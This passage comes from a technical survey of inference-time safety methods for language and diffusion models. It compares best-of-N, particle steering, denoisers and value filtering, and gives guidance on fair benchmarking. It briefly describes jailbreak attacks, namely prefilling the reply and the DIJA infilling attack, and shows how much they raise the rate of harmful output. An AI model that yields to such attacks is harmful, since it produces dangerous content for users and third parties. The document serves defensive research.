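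The table also makes steering look better than it should relative to best-of-N, because best-of-8 had less than a quarter of the time that steering with eight particles took. In that time, the same hardware could have drawn about 35 independent texts per prompt. The denoiser's 18 minutes, however, would not have been enough to draw a second text per prompt.

### Why did best-of-8 help so little?

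If the prompts had been equally hard and the filter perfect, best-of-8 would have left about 0.1% of the texts unsafe, but it left 38%. That gap is too large to be due to chance, although the true unsafe rate could easily be around 30%.

One explanation is that some prompts almost always lead to unsafe text. If 38 of the 100 prompts did so every time and the other 62 did so about 6% of the time, a single draw would be unsafe 42% of the time, and best-of-8 would still be unsafe 38% of the time even with a perfect filter. The judge might also produce this pattern. The paper measures unsafe rates with Llama Guard 3, which it says may see the prompt as well as the continuation. If the judge reacted to a toxic prompt, it would label every continuation unsafe, and drawing more samples would not lower the measured rate for that prompt.

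The other main explanation is that the filter and the judge disagreed. If all the prompts were equally hard, a filter that caught only 24% of the texts the judge considers unsafe and rejected 10% of the rest would leave 38% unsafe. A mismatch between the filter and the judge could produce results this poor. In the paper's breakdown of MDLM's output by hazard type, Llama Guard's most common category was defamation, meaning false statements that could harm a living person's reputation. A filter trained to detect insults and slurs could miss most of these.

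The paper and its appendices don't give enough information to decide between these explanations. They describe best-of-N as generating N texts and keeping the safe one, but don't name the filter or specify what happens when several texts pass or none does. For steering, they don't name the scorer, the potential or the batch size, and they describe the resampling schedule only as "at each step". The front page of the public code repository, *Safe Denoiser for Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026), describes the denoiser but mentions neither baseline. It links to a separate repository that contains the code.

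### A larger test on LLaDA and Dream

The first paper compared the methods on only one model because the public code for Feynman-Kac steering supported MDLM but not LLaDA. A follow-up, *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026), adapted steering to LLaDA and Dream and tested it on 600 prompts from each of two collections, with three random seeds. The scorer was a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, and the judge was Llama Guard 3, which received only the continuation. Steering resampled every four steps and used the difference potential.

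The table gives the percentage of unsafe texts. "Passes" is the number of generator passes per text (the NFE), and RTP stands for RealToxicityPrompts.

| Method | Passes | LLaDA, RTP | LLaDA, BeaverTails | Dream, RTP | Dream, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 32 | 38.6 | 38.6 | 46.8 | 38.7 |
| Safety-Aware Denoiser | 32 | 32.4 | 27.1 | 33.4 | 22.7 |
| Best-of-2 | 64 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 37.0 | 32.5 |
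| Two particles | 64 | 32.4 | 36.2 | 39.7 | 36.3 |
| Best-of-4 | 128 | 24.7 | 24.1 | 30.6 | 26.3 |
| Four particles | 128 | 26.2 | 34.6 | 31.3 | 32.7 |
| Best-of-8 | 256 | 19.0 | 18.6 | 24.6 | 20.0 |
| Eight particles | 256 | 20.6 | 28.2 | 25.1 | 27.8 |

Best-of-8 roughly halved the unsafe rate in all four settings, a much better result than on MDLM. The two tests are not directly comparable because these models are larger and generated only 32 tokens per prompt, compared with 1,024 for MDLM.

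Best-of-8 still fell far short of the ideal, and the published figures let us estimate why. On LLaDA with RealToxicityPrompts, the unmodified model wrote three texts for each prompt. The margin of error on its 38.6% unsafe rate would be 2.2 points if the three labels for a prompt were unrelated, and 3.9 points if they always agreed. The reported margin is 2.9 points, which implies that two texts for the same prompt are both unsafe about 23% of the time.

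With a perfect filter, best-of-2 would leave that 23% unsafe, but it actually left 30.6%. Best-of-8 left 19.0% unsafe. A perfect filter would have left 0.05% if all prompts were equally hard, or about 6% if their difficulty follows a beta distribution (a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1). Differences between prompts therefore explain part of the shortfall, and disagreement between the scorer and the judge probably explains more of it. The same may be true of MDLM, but the first paper doesn't report the margins needed to check.

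The follow-up tested best-of-N on two more text diffusion models, Duo and UDLM, which can revise any word at any step. On Duo, best-of-8 had the lowest unsafe rate of any method tested, at 33.1%. On UDLM, where 68.5% of ordinary texts were unsafe, best-of-N did no better than a single draw, either at N = 8 or at smaller values. These results make MDLM's small gain from best-of-8 look less unusual.

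#### Steering loses its advantage

On MDLM, eight particles had a lower unsafe rate than best-of-8, but the difference was well within the margin of error. In the follow-up, best-of-N had the lower rate in all 12 comparisons with the same number of candidates. The gaps on RealToxicityPrompts were at most 2.7 points. On BeaverTails, best-of-8 had a lower unsafe rate by 9.6 points on LLaDA and 7.8 on Dream, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. Steering also needed more scoring, which is not included in the count of passes.

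These results fit the earlier account of when steering helps. Safe continuations were not rare in these tests, so independent draws had a good chance of producing one. The scorer also rated each draft from a single guess at its missing words. *The Tokens Strike Back* does not explain why the gap was so much wider on BeaverTails, but the early scores may have been less reliable there.

#### The denoiser remains cheap, at a cost in quality

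The Safety-Aware Denoiser again reduced the unsafe rate in every setting with no extra generator passes. It was safer than best-of-2, which uses twice as many passes, in three of the four settings, and on Dream with BeaverTails it was also safer than best-of-4. Best-of-8 was safer than the denoiser in all four settings.

The denoiser did not keep its advantage in perplexity. On harmless prompts, it raised LLaDA's perplexity from 17.5 to 30.0 with one reference set and to 47.1 with the other, while best-of-8 raised it to 19.5 and eight particles to 18.2. On Dream, the denoiser raised perplexity from 15.5 to about 23. One likely reason is that Yusuf, Shin and colleagues chose the settings that gave the lowest unsafe rate and only afterwards measured quality on harmless text. The η values they chose were 3,000 and 10,000, versus 0.5 in the MDLM comparison.

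The follow-up's own method, SADDER, is meant to reduce this damage by correcting only some positions. It compares the model's internal state at each position with the average states for harmful and safe responses, and applies the correction where the harmful average is closer. On LLaDA with RealToxicityPrompts, this lowered the unsafe rate to 29.4%, slightly below the original denoiser's, and kept perplexity on harmless prompts at 18.4. But perplexity on the harmful prompts rose to 42.1, compared with 29.3 for the original denoiser and 21.1 for the unmodified model.

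Correcting each step can also be combined with choosing between finished texts. Drawing two texts with SADDER and keeping the better one gave an unsafe rate of 26.7%, compared with 30.6% for ordinary best-of-2 with the same number of passes, but it raised perplexity on the harmful prompts from 20.9 to 28.8. Ordinary best-of-4 reached 24.7% with a perplexity of 20.5, but used twice as many passes.

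## What have comparisons on autoregressive language models found?

Best-of-N has also been hard to beat on autoregressive models. In *Saffron-1* (2025), Qiu, Li and colleagues tested two search methods that work well on reasoning problems. With the same compute, both produced more unsafe answers than best-of-N.

### Search methods against a prefilled answer

Qiu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the generator and Llama Guard 3 1B as the scorer. They tested a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. For example, if the request is about distributing pirated films, the model might have to continue from "Step 1: Prepare the content:". They prefilled ten tokens, let the model write at most 32 more, and evaluated only the new text for safety.

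Of the two search methods, Rebase is a beam search that favors extensions with high safety scores, and DeAL uses Monte Carlo tree search. Saffron-1 is the paper's own method. Every method used the same average compute as best-of-32, measured in FLOPs. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful prompts.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 66.0% | 89.7% |
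| DeAL (tree search) | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Rebase (beam search) | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-32 | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Ai2 Refusals has 200 prompts, and the rates on Harmful HEx-PHI are consistent with 330 prompts. With sets this large, chance can't explain best-of-32's lead over the two search methods or Saffron-1's lead over best-of-32.

Qiu and colleagues blame the amount of computation that scoring requires. Best-of-32 needs only 32 scores. A search that keeps 32 sequences and compares ten possible next tokens for each needs 320 scores per token, or 10,240 for a 32-token answer. Even if caching lets the scorer process only one new token per score, ten calls to a 1-billion-parameter scorer take more arithmetic than one step of an 8-billion-parameter generator.

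A second experiment gives weaker support for this explanation. Doubling the number of extensions that beam search compared, from two to four, cut the attack success rate from 78.1% to 56.2% but raised compute from 122 to 320 trillion operations. Qiu and colleagues concluded that more exploration makes search less efficient, based on this measure:

efficiency = log(compute limit / compute used) / attack success rate

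The result depends on the limit, which was 500 trillion operations for beam search. With a limit of 5,000 trillion, the wider search is more efficient. The success rates are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that this experiment used only 32 prompts.

Best-of-32 reduced the attack success rate to 58%, but it would have reached about 3% if all the HEx-PHI prompts had been equally hard and the filter perfect. The paper doesn't say what judged whether an attack succeeded. If the judge was also Llama Guard 3 1B, filter errors can't explain the gap, so many prompts must have produced almost no safe draws. Steering should help most on such prompts, but in this test the compute used for scoring outweighed any benefit to the two existing search methods.

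### A scorer that rates every next token at once

Saffron-1 reduces this cost with a scorer that reads a prefix once and returns a separate score for every token that could come next. The search works like this:

1. For each of the N sequences kept so far, list the likeliest next tokens that together make up about 80% of the probability.
2. Call the scorer once per sequence and look up the scores of those tokens.
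3. Keep the N extensions with the highest scores, and repeat.

With 32 sequences and 32 tokens, Saffron-1 makes 1,024 scorer calls, however many extensions the search compares. It needed roughly 60 trillion operations to reach an attack success rate of about 40%, while the strongest baseline needed 190 trillion. Keeping more sequences lowered the attack success rate from 82.7% with one sequence to 55.8% with eight and 33.6% with 64.

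Saffron-1 shares a cache among sequences that start with the same tokens, as Lew and colleagues' sampler does. Best-of-N used the same cache in the comparison, so the cache alone does not explain Saffron-1's lead.

The new scorer needs training. Qiu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 1B to score about 4 million prefixes from existing conversations, then fine-tuned a copy of it to minimize

(predicted score of the next token − Llama Guard's score of the prefix with that token added)²

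Each example trains only the score of the token that came next, because scoring every alternative would take too long. Most predictions were within 1 point of Llama Guard's score, which ranges from about −10 to 10. Unlike the learned look-ahead functions described earlier, this scorer does not estimate how the generator will finish the text, so generators with the same token vocabulary can share it. Others need their own version.

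Some tokens, including many non-English ones, never appear in the training conversations, so their predicted scores are arbitrary. Saffron-1 bans these tokens, which would be a serious limitation in languages that the training data does not cover.

The paper's only evidence on text quality is example outputs. These are more varied than the stock refusals of a model trained to resist prefilling, but some are odd, such as one in which the model calls itself "a professional ethics enthusiast". The paper does not measure fluency or test harmless prompts, so it shows an advantage for Saffron-1 over best-of-N only in attack success rate. Methods matched on FLOPs may also take different amounts of time to run.

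### Leaving safe answers alone

A method that intervenes at every token can change answers that were already safe. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to limit these unnecessary interventions. The method uses a classifier to estimate each prefix's value V, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the unmodified generator writes the rest. It then excludes any next token that would bring V below a threshold c.

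In practice, the sampler applies first-pass sampling to single tokens. It draws one token and accepts it if its value is high enough. Otherwise, it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does.

Even with exact values, the filter does not produce the safe conditional distribution because, like token masking without weights, it does not favor allowed tokens that are more likely to lead to a safe answer.

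#### The bound on disturbed answers

For a prompt that gets a safe answer with probability p, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

The proof tracks the odds that an answer will be unsafe, (1 − V)/V, as the generator writes it, divided by their starting value, (1 − p)/p. Among answers that end safely, this ratio averages 1 at every step. By Ville's inequality, the ratio has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k. V can fall below c only if the ratio exceeds (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p), so the bound is 1 divided by that number.

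If 90% of answers are safe, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 11% of the safe answers, and a threshold of 0.1 at most 1.2%. The bound is useless on hard prompts. If only 5% of answers are safe, it reaches 100% at a threshold of 0.05.

The bound also requires exact values, which nobody has, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold from data. They generate answers to 1,000 held-out prompts, keep the safe ones, and record the lowest estimated value in each. For example, to disturb at most 25% of safe answers, they set the threshold so that about 25% of these lowest values fall below it. The guarantee on safe answers holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier requires a lower threshold, which prevents fewer unsafe answers. The guarantee also requires new prompts to resemble the held-out ones, and an attacker's prompts may not.

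The guarantee limits how many safe answers the filter changes, but it doesn't cap the number of unsafe answers. The filter can even make a safe answer unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, the unmodified model declines to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, while the filtered version starts to describe one.

#### What the filter achieved

The experiments used versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4. The table gives the results on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that includes many harmful requests. Without the filter, 84% of answers were safe.

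| Safe answers the filter may disturb | Safe | Helpful | Identical to the original | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

The strictest setting, which protects 95% of safe answers, produced no measurable gain in safety. Large gains required allowing the method to disturb nearly half of the safe answers. The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret because the judge was instructed to count compliance with a harmful request as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful, so a safety method should cause some of that fall.

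Einbinder and colleagues compared value filtering with three other methods that use the same value estimates, V. Controlled decoding multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), CARDS accepts or rejects tokens with a probability that depends on V, and ARGS adds a multiple of V to each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. All three changed every answer, whereas value filtering stayed much closer to the original model at similar levels of safety. Its balance of safety and helpfulness was similar to or better than theirs on two datasets, but it had no advantage on the third, PKU-SafeRLHF.

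The largest reported safety gap is probably misleading. On PKU-SafeRLHF, 93.5% of answers were safe with value filtering and 79.5% with controlled decoding, compared with 76% for the unmodified model. But that test used controlled decoding at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five settings in the main comparison, and allowed value filtering to disturb up to 85% of safe answers. Llama 3.1 8B both labeled the classifier's training data and judged the results. This probably affects all four methods similarly, but it may exaggerate their improvement over the unmodified model.

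#### How first-pass sampling might compare

The comparison does not include best-of-N or particle steering. First-pass sampling would have been an especially useful baseline because it returns the first answer unchanged if the filter accepts it, so the only safe answers it changes are those the filter wrongly rejects.

The paper's accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how well first-pass sampling would have done. On HH-RLHF, the classifier's results near the end of an answer are consistent with a test set of 700 answers in which it flagged 61 of 89 unsafe answers and 18 of 611 safe ones. As a filter on finished answers, it would disturb about 3% of the safe ones. If 16% of draws were unsafe and all prompts were equally hard, first-pass sampling would leave 5.8% of answers unsafe and take about 1.16 draws on average. Value filtering reached a similar 6.5% only when it could disturb up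 to 45% of safe answers.

Differences between prompts would make first-pass sampling do worse than this estimate. Value filtering can also display an answer while the model writes it, whereas first-pass sampling has to finish and check the answer first. Still, the estimate suggests that first-pass sampling, the simple baseline, might have matched value filtering.

### Keeping answers within a safety budget

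*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) included best-of-N in its comparison. In its method, InferenceGuard, a cost model scores each token for harm, and an answer counts as safe if its total score stays within a safety budget. The method repeatedly generates many 32-token continuations and keeps the best quarter. A trained network with about 0.7 billion parameters predicts which unfinished answers will stay within budget. If none looks safe, the method tries again and avoids the tokens that just failed.

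"Almost surely" means with probability one, but the proof applies to an ideal version of the method. The working version relies on a learned predictor and a limited search. It kept 91.0% of answers within budget on Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and 100% on Beaver-7B, which does.

The table gives the baseline results for Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF. One version of best-of-N ranks answers by a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety. The other heavily penalizes every answer that exceeds the budget, which makes it similar to filter-then-rank.

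| Method | Within budget | Helpfulness score | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Best-of-200, weighted sum | 54.2% | 5.25 | 58 |
| Best-of-500, weighted sum | 52.2% | 6.04 | 145 |
| Best-of-200, penalty | 60.1% | 7.51 | 58 |
| Best-of-500, penalty | 65.7% | 7.78 | 145 |

With 200 draws, switching from the weighted sum to the penalty made answers safer and more helpful. A weighted sum can select a very helpful answer that exceeds the safety budget, and it trades away helpfulness for extra safety when answers are already within the budget. A paper that reports only the weighted version would therefore understate how well best-of-N can perform.

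The same cost model selected and evaluated the answers, so by the paper's measure, best-of-N always found a safe answer if it had drawn one. If it drew 500 complete answers per prompt, about a third of the prompts had no safe answer among them. Safe answers to those prompts would then be very rare, which would explain why guiding the search helped so much. However, the paper also lists a block length of 32 tokens for best-of-N, so the draws may not have been complete, independent answers.

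### Stopping bad drafts early

Early scores can also reduce the compute that best-of-N needs. Speculative rejection, which *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) uses as a baseline on reasoning problems, starts several drafts and permanently drops those with low scores. Unlike particle steering, it does not copy the high-scoring drafts, so the surviving drafts remain as varied as independent draws. If the early scores rank the drafts correctly, it returns the same answer as best-of-N.

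In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025), the correlation with the scores of the full drafts was about 0.78 for scores after 32 tokens and above 0.90 for scores after 64 tokens. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.90 still means that about one pair of drafts in seven is ranked in the wrong order, though mostly pairs with similar scores. These results are for reasoning, and safety scores may behave differently.

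On HH-RLHF, the value classifier of Einbinder and colleagues scored a random unsafe answer as riskier than a random safe one about 95% of the time in the first quarter of the text and 96% in the last quarter. This is some evidence that early rejection could work for safety, but the comparisons mix answers to different prompts. The classifier may mostly be scoring the prompt, as the first version of HaloGuard did, which would not help in choosing between drafts for the same prompt.

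### Best-of-N without a safety classifier

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) selects answers by comparing the internal states of a safety-trained reasoning model with those of the original model. Unsafe answers tend to have states closer to the original's, so best-of-N can favor answers with less similar states. This selection method reduced attack success by 42% to 56% on average compared with a single draw, depending on the benchmark. The paper also lists utility changes of −7.8% and −17.6%. These figures use the best-performing layer for each model and benchmark, so they probably overstate what a user could expect from a layer chosen in advance. A similar score based on token probabilities did not substantially improve safety.

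Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, describe best-of-N as wasteful but don't test it. They compare their method only with the unmodified model and with Aligner, a trained model that rewrites answers. SDA generates an answer, has GPT-4.1 rate it, and then generates another, steering more strongly if the rating was low. The second answer needs two generator passes per token, one with safety instructions and one without, so the whole process takes about as many passes as three ordinary draws. Best-of-3 with GPT-4.1 as the scorer would have been a natural baseline. On two sets of harmful prompts, GPT-4.1, which also served as the judge, rated SDA's answer safer than the unmodified model's more often than it rated it less safe, by an average of 11.5 percentage points.

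None of these safety comparisons includes particle steering. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) applies it to autoregressive models without extra training, but aims to improve output in general. It restores variety after resampling by proposing random changes to the particles and accepting or rejecting them in a way that preserves the target distribution. Zhao and colleagues' toxic-story experiments are closer to a safety test, but they searched for unsafe text and relied on a trained look-ahead function.

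### Which comparisons matched compute?

Only the Saffron-1 comparison gave best-of-N and its competitors the same compute.

| Method tested | Compared with | Compute matched? | Measure of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saffron-1 | Best-of-N, beam search, tree search | Yes, to the average for best-of-32 | FLOPs |
| Value-filtered decoding | Three token-level steering methods | No, but speeds were similar | Tokens per second |
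| InferenceGuard | Best-of-N, beam search, token-level steering | No | Seconds per answer |
| Best-of-N with internal states | Single draw | No | None |
| SDA | Unmodified model, Aligner | No | None |

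## What does a fair comparison require?

A ranking of safety methods means little if the methods also differ in generator, scorer or budget. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the generator, prompt, sampling settings, scorer, selection rule, stopping rule and budget as one system, because changing any of them can change the result. They wrote this advice for reasoning problems, but it applies equally to safety.

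### Generator, scorer and judge

Every method should use the same generator, with the same temperature, number of steps and length limit. Length matters because a long text has more chances to become unsafe than a short one.

Methods that use a scorer should all use the same one. The Safety-Aware Denoiser doesn't use a scorer, so it should be tested both on its own and with the baselines' filter checking its finished texts. The second test shows whether the denoiser adds anything when a filter is already in place. The denoiser's reference texts should come from a different collection than the test prompts.

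The judge should be a different model from the scorer, trained on different data, and should see only the continuation, so that a toxic prompt can't affect the label. People should also label a random sample of outputs from every method. Their labels give s, the share of unsafe outputs that the judge catches, and f, the share of safe outputs that it wrongly flags. The corrected unsafe rate is then

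(measured rate − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a measured rate of 40% becomes 41%, but a measured rate of 10% becomes 6%. Each method needs its own s and f, because a change in writing style can change how often the judge is wrong.

### Tuning the baselines

Researchers usually spend more effort on their own method than on its competitors. Yusuf and colleagues list 14 nonzero strengths for the denoiser across their experiments, along with several correction windows and reference-set sizes. In their MDLM comparison, they report best-of-N at one value of N and steering at two particle counts.

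A fair comparison should tune the selection rule, filter threshold and batch size for best-of-N. It should list first-pass sampling separately, because that can use far less compute. It should test steering with at least two potentials, several values of λ, and schedules that range from a few rounds of resampling to many, including one that skips the early steps.

The best settings can differ between systems. Gao and colleagues compared two kinds of image generator, each with its best search method. They used beam search for ordered tokens and best-of-N for grid tokens. Using beam search for both would have exaggerated the advantage of ordered tokens.

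All tuning should use prompts that are not in the final test. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings on 100 prompts, and every setting has a true unsafe rate of 40%. If the errors are independent, the setting that scores best will have a measured rate of about 31%. Testing every setting on the same prompts correlates the errors, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Rawal and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing Flash-BoN's shortcuts on 120 separate prompts and keeping them for every benchmark.

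### Curves instead of single settings

A result at N = 8 doesn't show what happens at N = 2 or N = 64. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several strategies on eight open models and four reasoning datasets, and no strategy was best in every case. More samples can also make the result worse. In one test by Hariri and colleagues, increasing the number of answers from 1 to 80 raised the share of mathematics problems with at least one correct answer from 76% to 92%, but choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token lowered accuracy from 76% to 66%.

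A comparison should therefore plot unsafe rate, refusal rate and quality against the budget. For best-of-N this is cheap, because one bank of outputs can supply the whole curve. A researcher generates, say, 64 outputs per prompt, then scores and judges each of them once. If the outputs are sorted by score from lowest to highest, the chance that output i has the highest score in a random set of k is

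C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(64, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 8, the top output has a 12.5% chance and the next one 11.1%. Adding up these chances for the unsafe outputs gives the unsafe rate of best-of-8 on that prompt. The same bank can simulate first-pass sampling at any threshold and limit. Estimates become noisier as k approaches 64, where only one set is left.

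The bank also shows why best-of-N fails on a given prompt. The problem is the generator if none of the 64 outputs is safe, and the scorer if several are safe but the selected one isn't. In another test by Hariri and colleagues, 8% to 16% of questions had a correct answer in the bank that the selection rule didn't choose.

A bank can't replace separate steering runs because steering's particles affect one another. It shows how many draws first-pass sampling needs, but not how long they take on a real system.

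### Ways to match compute

The choice of what to hold equal between methods can matter more than the choice of method. In an earlier example, steering with four particles and 50 rounds of scoring took 28 seconds on one device, while each independent draw took 2.1 seconds, including scoring. The table shows how many draws best-of-N would get under each matching rule.

| Matched on | Draws for best-of-N | Best reason to use it |
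|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 4 | Isolates the effect of resampling |
| Generator passes | 4 | Gives the same count on any hardware |
| Generator passes and scorer calls | 5 | Includes scoring, though only roughly |
| Elapsed time | 13 | Reflects how long a user waits |
| Throughput under load | Depends on the traffic | Reflects what an operator pays |

Giving both methods the same number of candidates tests whether copying and dropping drafts during generation helps. This is the right test for understanding the algorithm, but it doesn't show which method to use, because it ignores the additional scoring that particle steering requires.

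Researchers with different hardware can compare results if they match methods on generator passes, as Zhang and colleagues did in their maze tests, or on arithmetic operations. The count should include everything the method does. Hariri and colleagues recommend using one unit to add up the computation for generation (including discarded drafts), scoring, deciding when to stop and making the final choice. Latency, throughput and peak memory can't be summed this way, so they belong in separate columns.

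Comparing methods at equal elapsed time is best for an interactive product. In the Flash-BoN tests, it reversed the ranking of best-of-N and breadth-first search. Such a comparison holds only for the hardware and software used, so a paper has to describe both. Rawal and colleagues ran their system before timing it because the first few runs are often slower.

The number of GPUs also affects the comparison. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, found that splitting a 14-billion-parameter model across four GPUs made it only 1.7 times as fast on average. Each answer arrived sooner but used about 2.4 times as much GPU time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ran more slowly on several GPUs than on one.

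Matching throughput is best for a busy service. The test sends requests at an increasing rate until, for example, one in twenty takes longer than an agreed limit. The highest rate each method can sustain shows how many GPUs the service would need. The latency limit is necessary because first-pass sampling can occasionally cause long waits even if it uses little compute on average.

A paper that proposes a faster safety method should usually compare methods mainly by elapsed time on stated hardware, and use a comparison with equal numbers of candidates as a diagnostic. If it also claims that the method is cheap to deploy, it should include the load test as well.

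### One-off costs

Some methods need work before the first request, such as training a scorer, collecting unsafe texts or searching for settings. The number of requests needed to recover that cost is

one-off cost / saving per request

with both measured in the same unit. Flash-BoN's search for shortcuts takes about three hours, or 10,800 seconds. On the smallest image generator, it then saves 210 seconds per image compared with a 300-second run of best-of-N that reaches the same score. If the search runs on the same hardware, it pays for itself after about 51 images.

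Suppose that tuning the Safety-Aware Denoiser takes 10 GPU-hours. On MDLM, the denoiser took about 11 seconds per text, best-of-8 took 72 and steering with eight particles took 313. The denoiser would save enough time to make up for its tuning after about 590 texts compared with best-of-8, and after about 120 compared with steering.

The formula assumes that the two methods produce equally safe and useful text. If they don't, part of the saving may come from producing less safe or less useful text. The upfront work can also recur, because the denoiser needs retuning for every new generator, while an existing safety classifier may need only a new threshold. If a baseline takes less time per request than the new method, the new method never makes up for its upfront work.

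### Harmless requests

Most requests to an ordinary service need no intervention, and a test made up only of harmful prompts doesn't measure how a method affects them. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests tend to produce unsafe answers. Best-of-8 draws 80,000 answers. First-pass sampling, which stops at the first answer the filter accepts, draws at most about 11,200 if it is limited to eight draws per request and the filter wrongly rejects 5% of safe answers.

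This changes the comparison with the denoiser, which made generation on MDLM 20% slower for every text. On harmless prompts, first-pass sampling with the same filter would be about 5% slower than a single draw, plus the time for scoring. On the toxic prompts, if 42% of draws were unsafe and the filter caught 90% of them, sampling would be about 69% slower. The denoiser would then save time on average only if at least 23% of prompts were like the toxic ones.

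Papers should report cost, refusals and quality separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Readers can then weight the two sets of results by the share of harmful requests in their own service. The harmless set should include prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

A system could also reserve steering for difficult requests. It would draw one output, return that output if it passes the filter, and start the particles only if it fails. This is an obvious baseline for any method said to use less compute than steering.

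### Refusals and failed searches

Each output should go into one of four groups: safe and useful, refusal, unsafe, or broken. Broken outputs include empty replies, repeated fragments, and texts cut off at a length limit. Cut-off texts can be common. In one test by Hariri and colleagues, 16% of a model's responses reached the length limit at high reasoning effort, while none did at low effort.

Every prompt has to stay in the total, including those on which a search ran out of time. Suppose a method finishes on 80 out of 100 prompts and gives unsafe answers to 10 of them. Dropping the 20 unfinished prompts gives an unsafe rate of 12.5%. If the deployed system would return an unsafe draft on each of those 20, the rate over all 100 prompts is 30%. If it would refuse them, the rate is 10%, with 20 additional refusals.

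Hariri and colleagues say that every selection rule needs a declared fallback and tie-breaking method. The tie-breaking method effectively determines the output when candidates tie for the top score, which can happen often. When Rawal and colleagues had a vision-language model rate images from 1 to 10, more than 80% of prompts had a tie for the top score, and about 30% had at least 20 images sharing it.

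### How many prompts?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between unsafe rates p and q at the usual 5% significance level, an unpaired test needs about

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

prompts for each method. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Giving every method the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed, because a prompt's difficulty affects all of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. If d is the share of prompts on which two methods get different labels, a paired test needs about 7.85 × d / (p − q)² prompts.

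The follow-up test on LLaDA gives a rough idea of d. A single ordinary text was unsafe 38.6% of the time, and two ordinary texts for the same toxic prompt were both unsafe about 23% of the time, so two texts would get different labels on about 31% of prompts.

| Unsafe rates | Unpaired, per method | Paired, d = 31% | Paired, d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% and 32% | 360 | 240 | 160 |
| 42% and 38% | 2,350 | 1,520 | 980 |
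| 33% and 32% | 34,400 | 24,300 | 15,700 |

The rows compare the unmodified model against eight particles, the unmodified model against best-of-8, and the denoiser against eight particles. The rates come from the MDLM comparison, and the original test had 100 prompts.

Showing that the denoiser and steering are equally safe requires an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. With d = 31% and equal true rates, about 1,060 paired prompts would give an 80% chance of showing that the two are within 5 percentage points.

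The standard paired test for yes/no labels is McNemar's test. It ignores prompts on which the methods agree and counts those that changed from unsafe to safe (b) and from safe to unsafe (c). If the methods are equally safe, each change is like a coin toss. The difference is significant at the 5% level if

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) > 3.84

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a free software library for such tests, switches to exact coin-toss probabilities when fewer than 25 labels changed.

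Comparing five methods with each other means testing ten pairs, so one pair may look significant by chance. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next by nine and so on, and if a corrected value is lower than the one before it, raises it to match. Chandrahas applied this correction to the published scores of nine language models on a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant, although a paired test might have found more of the gaps significant. Naming one main comparison in advance reduces the need for correction.

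#### Seeds and repeated draws

Each method should run with several random seeds, but three outputs for one prompt give less information than one output for each of three prompts. Treating outputs for the same prompt as independent makes the margin of error too small. The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples prompts and keeps all the outputs for each prompt together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

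The same paper includes a null test, which compares two sets of outputs from the same model. Any apparent difference between them comes from chance or an error in the procedure. For a safety comparison, this means running the unmodified generator twice under different names.

Resampling prompts doesn't capture all the variation between runs, because a new run would also produce new drafts. Hariri and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the whole procedure, including the search and final selection. They also recommend deriving each random seed from the run, prompt and draw number. Otherwise, a prompt can get different random numbers if the server processes its batches in a different order.

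### Why fixed prompts don't measure resistance to attack

A fixed set of prompts measures how a system handles those prompts, but attackers change theirs when an attempt fails. Yusuf and colleagues report that text diffusion models at first seemed unusually resistant to jailbreaks. Later work showed that the attacks had been designed for autoregressive models and didn't suit diffusion models.

The DIJA attack puts harmful text on both sides of the blanks a diffusion model has to fill. In tests on WildJailbreak, it raised LLaDA-Instruct's rate of harmful replies from 4.6% to 59.5%. With the denoiser, the rate under attack was still 57.4%.

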